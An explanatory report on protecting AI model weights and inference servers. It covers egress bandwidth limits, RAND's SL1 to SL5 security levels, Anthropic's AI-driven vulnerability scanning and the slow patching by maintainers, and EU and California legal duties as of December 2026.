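A company can reduce its normal traffic by removing a model's hidden reasoning before its answers leave the protected area, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. If a model writes nine hidden tokens for each visible one, this cuts the traffic by 90 percent. They acknowledge that a cap on outgoing traffic works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a company needs other controls if it isn't. One such control is Rinberg and colleagues' method of recomputing a sample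 of the answers to find hidden data.

A bandwidth cap does not protect small secrets. The LiteLLM attackers wanted passwords and keys, and a megabyte of those passes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in eight seconds. A customer's prompt takes less time. A cap does not protect a company's research methods either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can give some of these away in a short conversation.

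In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems. They were among more than 100 measures to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The company gave no figure for the cap, but said it hoped to lower it until a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being detected. It also found that its engineers had to learn how data was leaving its systems to set the limits, and that this helped them detect attacks.

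### RAND's security levels

RAND's five security levels describe how strong an attacker a company can resist. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a record of who used them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
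| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Researchers use the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on all outbound data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, or special tamper-proof hardware |

RAND based the levels on interviews with more than 30 experts and offers them as a guide for security teams, not as a formal standard. Anthropic designed its 2025 measures mainly to defend against sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3.

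RAND offers several ways to let researchers work with the weights at SL3. One is to let them run any code but limit the total output to, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Another example limit is one gigabyte per researcher per month, with at most 50 accounts. The second limit is much weaker. If RAND is right to treat a terabyte model as 100 gigabytes, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could copy it in two months, though one dishonest researcher would need more than eight years.

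At SL4, the cap covers every connection, and RAND suggests a limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, though it says the threshold needs more research. For a terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, an amount the service in the earlier example would send to its customers in 72 minutes. A limit this low could protect a training cluster or a research system, but not a popular chat service.

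The experts disagreed sharply about outbound limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or impossible. The experts argued most about measures that would slow down research, which partly explains both disputes.

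RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out what companies would have to start building now to reach it by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, and people would have to carry any large data transfer between buildings on encrypted drives.

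The draft admits that this rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Companies increasingly spread training over several data centres, so they have a strong commercial reason to resist it. The draft is also meant mainly for laboratories that use their most capable models internally to automate research. It is less useful to a company whose main business is answering millions of customers, because those answers have to leave the building.

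### AI finds flaws faster than people repair them

AI models can also reduce the damage by finding flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's scanning of open-source software is the largest effort with published figures. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the totals for 22 May 2026, and Anthropic's public dashboard gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
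|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The top row includes every crash or suspicion that a model recorded, before anyone checked it. Outside security companies have reviewed 6,376 of these findings and confirmed 94 percent. That share includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't easily reach the faulty code.

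The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still open rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate, the remaining flaws would take almost four years to fix even if no new reports arrived. These rates are approximate. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic removed many duplicates before the November count, so maintainers received more reports than the total includes.

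Anthropic gave SecurityWeek two reasons for the low number of repairs in May: most maintainers were still within the 90 days its policy allows before publication, and it was probably undercounting repairs. The 90 days have now passed for the flaws it had reported by then. Even if all 629 known repairs were for those flaws, they would account for only 39 percent of them.

Repair is slow because it still depends on people. A maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, decide how serious it is, change the code without breaking anything else, and release new versions. Users then have to install them, and the dashboard doesn't track whether they do. A model can draft the repair, but somebody who knows the project should check it.

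Human checking also limits how fast Anthropic can send reports. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Those maintainers have to find the false alarms themselves.

Maintainers say they are struggling. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool used by a vast number of programs, said that security reports had doubled in a year, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, hears from open-source projects and companies' own security teams that reports are overwhelming them. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject, but its account agrees with the figures.

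The Atlantic Council argues that AI companies should support the projects they scan instead of using them to show off their models. Seven organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have contributed to $12.5 million in grants meant to help maintainers sort and fix flaws. Slowing the scans would give maintainers some relief but would not keep the flaws secret. VulnCheck expects other people with AI tools to find many of the same flaws, and some of those people will be attackers.

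None of the flaws whose details Anthropic had published by 2 November was in a major inference engine such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp. Several were in software around the engine, including Linux, the web server nginx and the encryption library OpenSSL. The lack of published engine flaws is only weak evidence that the engines are safe, because Anthropic has named the affected projects for a small fraction of its findings. It usually keeps the rest private until the maintainers have had time to fix them.

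### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law sets few detailed rules for inference servers. Most of the relevant duties concern reporting an attack or describing a company's security, and several have not yet taken effect.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software in the EU to report flaws in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty extends to open-source components, so a company that sells a product built on vLLM must report an exploited flaw in vLLM. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, which can include someone inserting harmful code into a release, as happened to LiteLLM.

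The act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Foundations that support open-source projects used commercially have lighter duties and face no fines. The act generally doesn't cover a model that customers use only over the internet, unless the model is a necessary part of a product that the same company sells. The act may therefore apply to a company that sells an inference engine but not to a laboratory that runs a private one.

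From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to keep a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components that includes at least its direct dependencies. If a program uses a toolkit that in turn requires LiteLLM, the list must include the toolkit but can omit LiteLLM. With a complete list, an operator could find every affected server within minutes of a warning. The act does not require manufacturers to publish the list, and some prefer not to because attackers could also use it to work out which flaws to try.

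Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the EU's AI Act to protect the model and the hardware it runs on. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks them to state which attackers they intend to resist and to protect unreleased weights from outsiders and dishonest employees. The code's security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, since stealing the weaker model would give an attacker little.

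California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an independent audit. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

California's privacy rules will require businesses that handle large amounts of personal information to arrange yearly cybersecurity audits, and the largest must certify their first by 1 April 2028. Prompts often contain personal information, so these audits could cover an AI company's inference servers. The auditor can be an employee if the company keeps the role independent. The audits check how a company protects people's data, and would not necessarily reveal whether its servers return the right answers.
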